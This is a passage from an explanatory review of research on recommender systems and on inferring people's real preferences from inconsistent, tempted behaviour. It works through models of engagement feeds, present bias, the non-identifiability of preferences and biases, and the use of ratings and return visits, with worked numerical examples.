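In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, our reader can only accept the feed or stay away. Real recommenders respond to what she does, so she might be able to train hers to show more finance. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies what this would take, using a game between users and an algorithm that maximises engagement.

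The algorithm recommends one item at a time. The user's system 2 decides whether to engage with it, and if she does, system 1 determines for how long. Her reward depends on the item, and the algorithm's payoff is the time she spends on it. The algorithm has to estimate what kind of user she is, and it updates that estimate each time someone engages or refuses.

Shirali focuses on a case with two items, one of which holds everybody's attention for longer. Some users also find that item more rewarding, so maximizing engagement serves their interests. Others, including our reader, get more from the other item. Suppose she spends 10 minutes on a gossip story once she opens it and 5 minutes on a finance article, but gets a reward of 8 from gossip and 10 from finance. If she opens whatever appears, the algorithm gains nothing by showing her finance, even with exact data on her preferences. To change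 that, she has to open gossip fewer than half the times it appears, so that it brings in less on average than the 5 minutes that finance would.

The same person can be in either group at different times. In Shirali's example, someone wants calm music while working but loves a singer whose songs are too distracting, so the singer is a good recommendation in the evening but not during work. The game also applies to chatbots. An engineer who wants a quick answer does better with a short conversation, while a company that charges for each call earns more from a long one.

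Shirali models the situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. The users commit first, by fixing how often they will engage with each item, and the algorithm responds. Whether moving first helps our reader depends on how far ahead she looks, because refusing gossip means giving up its reward now for better recommendations later.

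Shirali defines the burden of alignment as the shortest horizon over which a user must plan in order to steer the algorithm effectively. There may be no such burden if enough other users share her tastes, because the algorithm would lose too much engagement from their refusals if it started with gossip. If there are too few of them, she must refuse gossip to show what kind of user she is, and this pays off only if

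horizon > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where r_b is her reward from the better item and r_a is her reward from the tempting one. With rewards of 10 and 8, the critical horizon is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 steps. If she accepts gossip, she gets 8 at every step. If she refuses the first story, she gets nothing at that step and 10 at each step afterwards. After five steps she has 40 either way, and from then on refusing is better.

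In the formal model, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the user values each step compared with the one before. If her horizon is shorter than 5 (a γ below 0.8), she opens all the gossip, and the algorithm keeps recommending it. She loses 2 units at every step compared with a feed of finance articles, so her total loss grows for as long as she uses the app.

The critical horizon grows as the two rewards get closer. It would be 10 steps if gossip were worth 9 to her, and 100 steps if gossip were worth 9.9. A long horizon makes steering hard, but when the rewards are close she also loses less at each step by giving up. The burden is more serious if it recurs, as it can when Shirali lets a user's type change from one session to the next. Someone who has taught the algorithm what she wants while working may have to teach it again the next day.

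### An extra click

Shirali then adds a small button that users can press to show that they are not interested. Pressing it takes a little effort and brings no direct reward, but the algorithm can see it. As long as the effort is small enough, the critical horizon falls to

(r_b − (k·r_a − c)) / (r_b − r_a)

Here c is the penalty for clicking, and k is the time she spends on the better item divided by the time she spends on the tempting one. In the example, k is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. If the penalty is 1, the critical horizon is (10 − (4 − 1)) ÷ 2 = 3.5 steps instead of 5.

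Without the button, she has to refuse gossip completely to make her type clear, and she gets nothing at that step. With the button, the click makes her type clear, so she can still open gossip almost half the time. Her expected reward is then about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 at the first step and 10 at each later step. After 3.5 steps, her total equals what she would get from accepting gossip every time, at 8 per step.

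Pressing the button does not by itself get our reader less gossip. If she pressed it and then opened every gossip story anyway, an algorithm that maximises engagement would keep recommending gossip, even if it had inferred exactly what she wanted. She also has to reduce the engagement that gossip generates by skipping more than half of it. A platform that wanted to serve her could respond to the button directly, or it could train its recommender on something other than engagement. Shirali mentions long-term returns and lasting value to the user as possible targets, and other researchers have tried to estimate both from return visits and ratings.

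The click is useful because it gives system 2 a way to communicate that does not depend on what she reads, not because it takes effort. In the formula, the critical horizon is shortest, at 3 steps, when the effort of clicking, c, is close to zero, and a click with c = 4 would save nothing. This is an argument for putting such a button within easy reach instead of inside a menu.

### Assumptions about the feed and the user

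Both models leave out features of real apps that could change their conclusions. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are independent and that the feed does not change during a session. If a real feed responds to a click on gossip with more gossip, p may rise as the session goes on, and the user may get stuck for longer than the formula predicts. The feed in Shirali's game does adapt, but a user's tenth gossip story is as rewarding as her first. Neither model allows for habits that build over months, though Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence from Allcott and colleagues (2022) that habit formation may play a major part in overuse.

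The assumption of a fully rational system 2 matters even more. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, nobody opens an app that she should expect to make her worse off, because system 2 correctly predicts how much time she will waste. If our reader thinks p is 0.8 on the gossip app when it is really 0.9, she expects a session to be worth 1, but on average it leaves her 4 worse off, and she keeps coming back until she corrects her estimate. Users who misjudge themselves this way would also weaken the evidence from visitor numbers, since they would not leave when the model predicts.

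System 2 may not control the decision to open an app. Ahmed and colleagues cite a six-week field experiment with 280 people who used One Sec, a program that makes people wait briefly when they open an app and lets them cancel. People opened the apps 57% less. The size of the drop suggests that many launches were impulsive, though some people may just have disliked waiting.

The users in Shirali's game need even more foresight. They know what every item is worth to them and can commit to a rule such as opening only 40% of gossip stories, and the algorithm knows the rules that all groups of users follow. Our reader would find it hard to keep to such a rule if gossip tempted her before she had decided whether to open it. Shirali cites some support for the more modest idea that people try to influence their feeds. In laboratory and online experiments by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues,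 users changed their behaviour to affect later recommendations, but this does not mean that they plan as far ahead as the game requires.

Some psychologists reject the division into two systems. According to the value-based choice theory that Ahmed and colleagues favour, a person makes a single calculation in the moment, weighing the expected reward against the effort and the alternatives. Kleinberg and colleagues say they use the two systems only as a convenient way to represent inconsistent choices. Their calculations could still hold under a different psychological explanation, provided that people read items they would rather have skipped.

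Neither paper fits its model to data. The values of p, q, v and the rewards in these examples are invented, and neither paper indicates how moreish any real platform's feed is. The models show that long sessions are compatible with very different levels of welfare, but not how often real users are in the position of the reader on the gossip app.

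## Inferring preferences from biased choices

Engineers who have only records of behaviour can infer preferences from them if they make assumptions about how people decide. In inverse planning, they start with a model that predicts what someone with particular preferences and weaknesses would do. They then work backwards from what a person actually did to the preferences that best explain it. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

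The backward step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(explanation | choices) ∝ P(choices | explanation) × P(explanation)

An explanation combines a set of preferences with a way of deciding. The first factor on the right is how likely the person's choices would be if the explanation were true. The second is the prior, which is how plausible the engineer found the explanation before seeing those choices.

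### The walker who passes a doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applies this method to simulated people choosing where to eat. One of them, Alice, can go to a vegetarian café or to either of two identical branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the branches, and she goes in there instead. Ordinary rational choice can't explain this path. If Alice preferred the café, she would have walked on, and if she preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the other branch, which is closer to her starting point.

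Evans and colleagues explain Alice's path by hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 5 and the café is worth 12. At the start, the café is 6 steps away and worth 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7 to her, while the nearer branch is 3 steps away and worth 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, so she heads for the café. At the door of the branch on her route, a doughnut is worth 5 and the café, 2 steps further on, is worth 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so she chooses the doughnut.

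Alice is naive, meaning she plans as if her later self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth, a sophisticated walker with the same tastes, knows that she would give in at the shop door. She takes an 8-step route that avoids the shop, because the café is still worth 12 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.33 to her, slightly more than the nearer doughnut. An engineer whose model allowed only for random errors would have to treat both Alice's turn and Beth's detour as errors.

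Suppose Alice's path has a probability of 0.3 if she is naive and prefers the café, and 0.02 if she prefers doughnuts and makes random errors. If the engineer considered the two explanations equally plausible before seeing her path, the probability that she prefers the café is 0.3 ÷ 0.32, or about 94%. If the engineer considered random errors nine times as plausible as naivety, the probability is about 63%.

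The walkers may also have false beliefs. Alice may not have known that the nearer branch was open, and Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. Evans and colleagues therefore jointly infer the walker's tastes, her beliefs, her type (naive, sophisticated or free of present bias), the strength of her discounting and her rate of random error. This gives a probability for every combination, so the engineer can see when several explanations remain plausible.

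A bias that the engineer understands can even make choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path reveals nothing about her preference. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an engineer who knows she is optimistic can infer which one she prefers.

Alice is fictional, so she has no real preferences against which to check the model's inferences. Evans and colleagues instead compared them with people's judgments. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's path. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.

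In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three most likely explanations were the same as theirs. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it explains Alice's path only if the café is attractive enough for her to set out for it but not enough for her to resist a doughnut. With the numbers above, the café would have to be worth between 8.75 and 15.

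The last experiment is closest to learning from a click log. A walker ate doughnuts twice and once took Beth's detour to the café. The model gave a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café, whereas a version without present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought she preferred the café.

Evans and colleagues count this as a majority, but their 7-point margin of error includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 single answers would be about 14 points. The share of people who chose the café is also different from one judge's degree of confidence. The result still suggests that people don't just count choices, because if they did, almost all of them would have picked doughnuts.

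### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

The café's undiscounted value is a natural candidate for Alice's ideal preference only if her discounting is an error. Evans and colleagues assumed it was. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a system with enough data could do without such assumptions.

They separate a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Suppose our reader always opens finance articles in the morning and gossip at night. All of these explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

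| What she wants | How she decides | The best feed for her |
|---|---|---|
| Finance in the morning, gossip at night | She always picks what she wants most | What she already reads |
| Gossip in the morning, finance at night | She always picks what she wants least | The opposite of what she reads |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | Any feed |
| Finance at all times | She picks what she wants in the morning and gives in to temptation at night | Finance |
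| Gossip at all times | She picks what she wants least in the morning and most at night | Gossip |

More clicks would not help, because the explanations also predict the same future behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Whatever feed the app chooses, some reward function that fits her clicks rates it below the best feed by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

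Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program that explains the reader's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The explanations in the first three rows of the table add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the simplest.

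The sensible explanation in the fourth row is probably longer, since it must also specify how strong the temptation is and when it counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational. But the fifth row is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It reverses the fourth row's reward and planner, which adds little more than two minus signs, so an engineer can't use simplicity to determine whether the reader wants finance or gossip.

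These results assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a real app with incomplete records faces a harder problem. They also assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest code, but they would first need to know which explanation was sensible.

The theorem shows that a learner needs a normative assumption, as well as observations of behaviour, to infer preferences. It does not show that people have no preferences, or that nobody can learn them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong, so the people judging must share assumptions of this kind.

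Even the ideal ratings in the news experiment depend on the assumption that people can report their ideals, since moving a slider to 75 is also behaviour. But this assumption is much weaker than a complete theory of people's biases.

An engineer could also look at how a person reached a decision. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player calls a bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are stronger, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and infer from his confidence that his cards are stronger. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, if they could tell what each step in it meant.

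### Learning biases where the goal is known

A researcher who knows what people want in some tasks can learn what mistakes they make there, and then use that knowledge to infer what they want in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated agents that moved around small mazes with rewards on some squares. There were six types of agent: rational agents, naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and agents that were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a version that made random errors, which brought the total to twelve.

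The researchers used 7,000 mazes with known rewards to train a neural network to imitate an agent's planning. They then adjusted the estimated rewards in 1,000 other mazes until the network's predicted moves matched the agent's. They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. They tested this second method with and without first training the network to plan rationally, a step that assumes people are close to rational.

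The table gives averages over the twelve types of agent. The middle column measures how well a perfect plan for the inferred rewards would score on the agent's true rewards. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published results for each type.

| Method | Share of the possible reward | Moves predicted correctly in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% | 59% |
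| Assume random errors only | 80% | 59% |
| Learn the biases from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Learn both together, starting from rationality | 86% | 61% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 3% | 69% |

The method in the last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted behaviour best for every type of agent but learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. An engineer who compared the methods by how well they predicted behaviour, as recommender researchers usually do, would have chosen the one that was worst at learning preferences.

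Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. For the rational agent, an exact calculation that assumed rationality recovered 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their conclusion depends on the agent, however, because for one that was rational apart from random errors, the same calculation recovered only 9%, while the network recovered 91%.

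Researchers could set people similar tasks, such as mazes with cash prizes, where it is fairly safe to assume they want the money. But the method works only if people have the same biases in these tasks as in tasks where their goals are unknown, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. For example, our reader might plan perfectly in a maze but still be unable to resist clicking on a headline.

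A system that learns someone's weaknesses could also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that offered each user one of 1,000 videos every day and tried to get them to watch it to the end. When the system knew users' tastes and their susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers, they finished about 77% of the videos. But on average the videos left them 2.4 points worse off, on the researchers' scale, than whatever else they could have done. When the system always chose the video closest to their tastes, users finished only 46% but gained about 3 points.

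Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning values directly is better than learning biases and deducing the values from behaviour. The simulation supports this only for systems whose goal is to maximise viewing. An engineer who wants to correct a click log for the effect of cliffhangers has to know how strong that effect is.

### Asking people what counts as a bias

Normative assumptions can also come from the person herself. In the blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes treating her revealed preferences as the sum of what she really wants and a bias, where something counts as a bias only if she agrees that it is one. A system would look for factors in her decisions that she would rather not have, such as worry or prejudice. It would also look for standards that her decisions don't meet but that she wants them to, such as consistency over time.

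Suppose the app finds that our reader opens gossip on 80% of evenings when she has slept badly and 30% of evenings when she has slept well. It could ask whether she wants tiredness to influence what she reads. If she says no, the engineer can use the 30% figure for every evening. Her one answer would then correct thousands of clicks, whereas an ideal rating covers only one article. If she says yes, because gossip is how she rests, the engineer can keep the 80% figure for evenings when she has slept badly. She would then be like the exhausted woman who put off her report to watch a film and was glad she did, though a model of present bias would have classified that choice as a lapse.

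The proposal uses second-order preferences to label causes of behaviour instead of items. It works only for causes that the person can recognise, and people are often unaware of their prejudices. The labels may also conflict. Someone may want to stop procrastinating, but not if this would make her less imaginative. Armstrong answers that higher-order preferences override lower ones, so a third-order preference for imagination could limit the second-order preference against procrastination. He admits that people might want to weigh these preferences against each other instead, and that it isn't clear how they would do this.

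A system that asks the questions could also influence the answers. To reduce this risk, Armstrong suggests inferring what the person wanted from data that the system can't affect, such as her behaviour over the past year. But she may never have expressed a view on tiredness and gossip during that year. The system would then have to estimate what she would have said if someone had asked, and its choice of questions would matter again.

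### Giving more weight to deliberate choices

Engineers can infer people's ideals without asking them anything if they assume that deliberate choices reflect those ideals better than automatic ones do. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge and colleagues suggested using signals such as search queries and the speed of interactions to help tell the two apart. But the data do not determine how much weight each kind of choice should get. Suppose our reader taps on eight gossip headlines within a second of seeing them and types two searches about pensions. Pensions lead by 10 to 8 if each search counts as much as five taps, but gossip leads by 8 to 6 if each search counts as much as three.

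Speed is also an imperfect sign of deliberation. A reader may quickly open a finance page out of a habit she formed on purpose, and hesitate between two gossip stories because they look equally good. And people can deliberate carefully about how to satisfy a desire they reject, as when an unwilling addict plans how to get his next dose.

Deliberate choices can still reflect preferences that a designer might dislike. Ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group in Agan and colleagues' Facebook study, but less from their political opponents in Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit. Giving more weight to deliberate choices would therefore probably correct some biases but strengthen some loyalties.

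### Fitting preferences and errors to language models

Researchers can't look up a person's true preferences to check an inference, but they can assign preferences to a language model. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in October 2026 with three models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They wrote 24 sets of instructions describing different priorities. For 23 of these, they also defined numerical targets to compare their estimates with.

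The models played three games, each with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In one they contributed to a shared fund, in another they paid to avoid a collective loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. Abels and colleagues scored each outcome with the formula

U = m·[(1 − a)·own + a·other] − e·|own − other| + v·environment

Here "own" and "other" are the two players' earnings. The weights m, e and v measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The sizes of m, e and v add up to 1. A second set of parameters describes imperfect decisions: imprecise choices, discounting of later rounds, looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. A player might contribute little because of indifference to the partner or poor planning, so the researchers estimated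 both sets together using Bayes' rule.

Each game had 500 scenarios. The researchers fitted the parameters to three quarters of them and predicted the choices in the rest, rotating the held-out quarter until they had predicted every scenario. Fitting preferences and decision errors together predicted choices better than keeping the preferences at their assigned values and fitting only the errors. This was true on all six measures in all three games. The joint fit also did better on most measures than a version that fitted preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions.

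The estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between targets and estimates, but they were less accurate in detail. The average estimate of the weight on money was nearly the same when the assigned weight was one third (0.47) as when it was one half (0.48). When the instructions were to care only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in the collective-loss game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

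Parameters fitted in one game also helped to predict choices in the others. Without refitting, they usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the assumption that a model acted perfectly on its assigned preferences. This suggests that the estimates captured something more general than habits in a single game.

Predictions on the held-out data improved when the estimated preferences were allowed to move away from the known targets. The language models may not have followed their instructions exactly, in which case the estimates describe their behaviour better than the targets do, or the fit may have counted some decision errors as preferences. Better predictions are not enough to tell which happened, as the last row of Shah and colleagues' results shows. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision-making jointly does not uniquely separate the two.

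The fit also relied on normative assumptions. The researchers chose the four things an agent could care about, and their priors favoured decisions close to perfect maximisation. These choices were reasonable for short games with stated rules. But a person reading the news has more motives, her beliefs are unknown, and there are no instructions to check her estimated preferences against.

The experiment also did not include temptation, since each set of instructions described one set of priorities and none gave a model both an impulse and a wish to resist it. Researchers could assign both and test whether joint fitting can distinguish them. Even if it can, they would still need reason to think people's temptations follow the same model.

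## Separating lasting value from temptation with ratings and return visits

An engineer who has only records of choices, such as clicks, must rely heavily on assumptions about how people decide. A second kind of record can help if value and temptation influence it in different proportions than they influence clicks. Recommender researchers have tried using ratings people give afterwards, the times when they return to an app, and a button they rarely press.

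### Enrichment, temptation and the alternative

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia* by post and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

Their model gives every item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is the value the item gives her, and temptation, v, is its separate pull on her choice. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

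choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on enrichment when she chooses. Gul and Pesendorfer used u and v in a similar way, but in their model resisting temptation takes effort, while in this one she can turn down an item without effort.

Her options always include an outside option, which is whatever she could do instead of using the app. Suppose λ is 0.25 and her outside option is online gambling, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6. Its choice score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 6 = 4.75. The app can recommend one of three videos:

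| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | What she does | Enrichment she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a history documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | Gambles | 1 |
| B, a popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | Watches it | 5 |
| C, celebrity gossip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | Watches it | 2 |

Video B is the best recommendation, although A is more enriching and C is more tempting. Offering B and C together would be worse than offering B alone, because she would pick C and get 2 instead of 5. If people always chose what was best for them, adding an option could not make them worse off.

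Now suppose her outside option is studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1. Its choice score is only 3.25, so she would watch any of the three videos instead and get an enrichment of 9, 5 or 2. The app would serve her best by recommending nothing, or something dull enough that she would choose to study.

The app may not know whether she would otherwise study or gamble. If she would study with probability s and gamble the rest of the time, recommending nothing gives her 1 + 9s on average, while video B always gives her 5. Recommending nothing is therefore better when s exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

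Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform should choose the item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round, counting what the user gets if she turns the item down. The platform doesn't need to save good items for later, even though users in the model never consume the same item twice. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option is available at the time. The model suits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than it suits social feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

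### Learning both values from ratings and clicks

In practice, the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume that a rating depends on the same two values as a choice but with a larger λ, since people usually think more when rating something than when picking it. If λ is 0.75 for ratings, the gossip video's rating score is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75, compared with its choice score of 7.25. An engineer who knew both scores and both values of λ could solve the two equations and recover u = 2 and v = 9.

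Real data are less complete. A click shows only which option had the highest score, and the weights are unknown, so the researchers estimate everything together. They represent each user and each item by two short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, one for enrichment and one for temptation. To get an item's enrichment for a user, the model multiplies the matching entries of their enrichment vectors and adds the results. With a user vector of (1, 0.5, −1) and an item vector of (4, 2, −1), the enrichment is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Every user's first entry is 1, so an item's first entry is the enrichment it offers people in general. The other entries capture personal taste.

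Training adjusts these vectors, the weights and the estimates for outside options to minimise a single loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. The loss combines the squared error in predicted ratings with a penalty whenever an option the user rejected has a higher choice score than the one she picked. If the model predicts a rating of 3.5 and she gives 4, the squared error is 0.25. If the video she chose scores 5 and one she rejected scores 6, the penalty is 1. With a weight of one half on each, the loss is 0.625.

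The method needs several assumptions, each of which helps to determine something different:

| Assumption | What it helps to determine |
|---|---|
| The platform can convert a rating into an exact score | The scale on which the model measures u and v |
| People weigh enrichment more when rating than when choosing | Which of the two values is enrichment |
| A few vector entries are enough, and personal tastes average out to zero across users | Values for items that a user has not tried, and the general appeal of each item |
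| Choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution | How likely the user is to turn an item down |
| The platform knows the average enrichment of outside options, for example from a short survey, and it is unrelated to their choice scores | What the user gets when she turns an item down |

The second assumption is normative. Without it, an engineer could swap the labels "enrichment" and "temptation", replace every λ with 1 − λ and fit the ratings and clicks equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations have the same structure. The engineer chooses between the two labellings by giving the name "enrichment" to whatever counts for more in ratings. This is reasonable if ratings show what people value on reflection, but a viewer may also give a thriller five stars simply because it gripped her.

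The last assumption fails in the example of gambling and studying, where the more tempting alternative is the less enriching one. Suppose that without the app, the viewer would gamble on half of her evenings and study on the other half, for an average enrichment of 5.5. She would accept the history documentary only on evenings when she would otherwise have studied. A platform that treated enrichment and choice scores as unrelated would estimate her average enrichment with the documentary at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 7.25, but she would actually get 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, less than the 5.5 she would get without the app. A survey would have to ask what she does when a recommendation fails to tempt her, as well as how she usually spends her time.

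### Simulated viewers and real film ratings

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. Users saw random lists of 15 items for the first 25 rounds, and a recommender chose the lists for the next 50. The researchers compared their method with ranking by enrichment alone, by temptation alone, by ratings and by predicted clicks.

Their method gave users the most enrichment in every reported scenario, even when it had to estimate users' values from past ratings and choices. It also did best when the items' values had a more skewed distribution. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks or temptation also beat ranking by ratings or enrichment, because it kept people away from less enriching activities. A feed that ranked only by ideal preferences could therefore leave people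 with less of what they value than an ordinary engagement feed, if they responded by going elsewhere.

The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes people do, so the results show that the method can work if its assumptions are roughly right, but not whether they hold for real people.

The second test used MovieLens, a database of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films a website recommended or which of them people then chose, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the clicks. They treated each rating in a sample as a choice, ordered the choices by rating date, and worked out what a ratings-based recommender would have suggested each time. If the person had rated a film outside the sample, the researchers counted it as an outside option. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings are free of temptation, so that each rating measures enrichment directly.

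They estimated temptations and choice weights from these data, treated the estimates as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, so nobody actually watched a film that their method had recommended. The method again beat recommenders based on ratings and clicks. But they had already proved it optimal for a platform with this knowledge of its users, so another method could hardly have won.

The simulated clicks may also be a poor guide to temptation. People don't watch films on MovieLens, so someone may rate a film long after choosing it. The outside options were also films, so the test could not show whether a viewer would have been better off doing something else, such as sleeping.

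An engagement feed can serve people badly even without temptation. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model users who always pick the best option available, which may be off the platform. The platform shows two items at a time. Most users prefer popular items, but a small minority would benefit greatly from niche ones. If the minority is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items, because a user who loves an item adds no more engagement than one who mildly likes it.

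Besbes and colleagues compared this with a policy that starts with one item of each type and drops the niche one if the user's choices suggest that she doesn't like it. For a far-sighted platform, the policy reduced engagement by only 0.12% and raised average utility by 53.4%, although nearly all of the gain went to the few users who loved niche items. Variety helps in this model because users can ignore whatever doesn't suit them. In the model of Anwar and colleagues, a more varied list is also more likely to contain a video that tempts users away from something better. A platform that shows people new things to learn their tastes has to weigh both effects.

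### The timing of return visits

Few people rate what they read, but every app can record when they come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses these return times to infer utility, meaning value to a person's forward-looking system 2. Its central assumption is that a valuable session still makes people more likely to return long after it ends, while the effect of a tempting one fades quickly.

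They model visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The expected number of visits per day at a given moment is

rate = m + sum over past sessions of [a₁d₁·exp(−d₁s) + a₂d₂·exp(−d₂s)]

Here m is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and s is the time since a past session. A session triggers a₁ extra visits on average through system 1, which is impulsive, and this effect decays at rate d₁. The corresponding values for system 2 are a₂ and d₂, and the researchers assume that its effect decays more slowly (d₂ < d₁). Both a₁ and a₂ depend on how well the session's content matches a latent vector for the user, which represents moreishness for a₁ and utility for a₂.

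Suppose d₁ is 4 and d₂ is 1, with time in days. A gossip session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a finance session has the reverse. Each triggers half an extra visit on average, but at different times:

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after gossip | Extra visits per day after finance |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
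| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Gossip has the larger effect for the first 11 hours, and finance does after that. An engineer could tell the sessions apart by the timing of visits, but not by their number alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data of this kind determine both the user's vectors, because only one pair of fast and slow effects can produce a given pattern of decay. If the two effects faded at the same speed, an engineer could recover only their sum. The proof also requires that the app already has accurate descriptions of its items and that a user's sessions vary enough to cover every dimension of taste.

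A harder condition to meet is that what the app shows at a given time must not depend on when the user visited before. Most recommenders violate this condition whenever they update a feed after a visit. A platform could meet it by showing some users randomly chosen items for a while, but their feeds would be worse during that time.

The theorem guarantees that the estimates eventually become accurate, but that may take a very long time. In one experiment, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people with similar behaviour, which would make the method more practical but less personal.

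All their tests used synthetic data that followed the model. The estimates became more accurate with more sessions and a larger gap between the two decay rates. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by engagement, which the researchers represented as the sum of the utility and moreishness vectors, did much worse when the two vectors pointed in different directions.

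A platform that used this method would still have to avoid maximising return visits themselves. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its number of daily users by making sessions so tempting that people kept coming back on impulse. Their approach uses visits as evidence for learning the utility that produces the slow effect.

### Habit as a reason to return

A habit can also affect visits for a long time, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. How much this matters depends on what triggers the habit. If our reader opens the app every morning whatever it showed her the day before, the habit mostly adds to m and has little effect on the estimated value of any session. But if a week of gossip gives her a habit of checking for more, the model will attribute her later visits to a slow effect of gossip. The app would then treat gossip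 as valuable and recommend more of it, which would strengthen the habit.

Allcott and colleagues' findings on habit, and the impulsive app launches in the One Sec experiment, make it a real possibility that some return visits come from habit or impulse. But Agarwal and colleagues cite research that found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention. They expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement on average, even if their model is only approximately right. If so, there may still be an exception for the people with the strongest habits, who probably need the correction most.

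The method can also underrate content that solves a problem. If an article tells our reader all she needs to know about her pension, she may have no reason to open the app again that month. An engineer could check for both errors by asking a sample of users for ideal ratings and seeing where those ratings differ from the slow effect.

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who combine a habitual system, which repeats previously rewarded actions, with one that plans ahead. The recommender also has two parts. The first earns a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The second earns a point when she avoids content and loses one when she stays too long.

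In 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, a recommender that only maximised engagement led to compulsive use among most users who found most content addictive. The two-part recommender made compulsive use less common, but many users eventually left altogether. When the researchers updated both parts after every interaction, more users settled into a mixture of social media and healthier activities.

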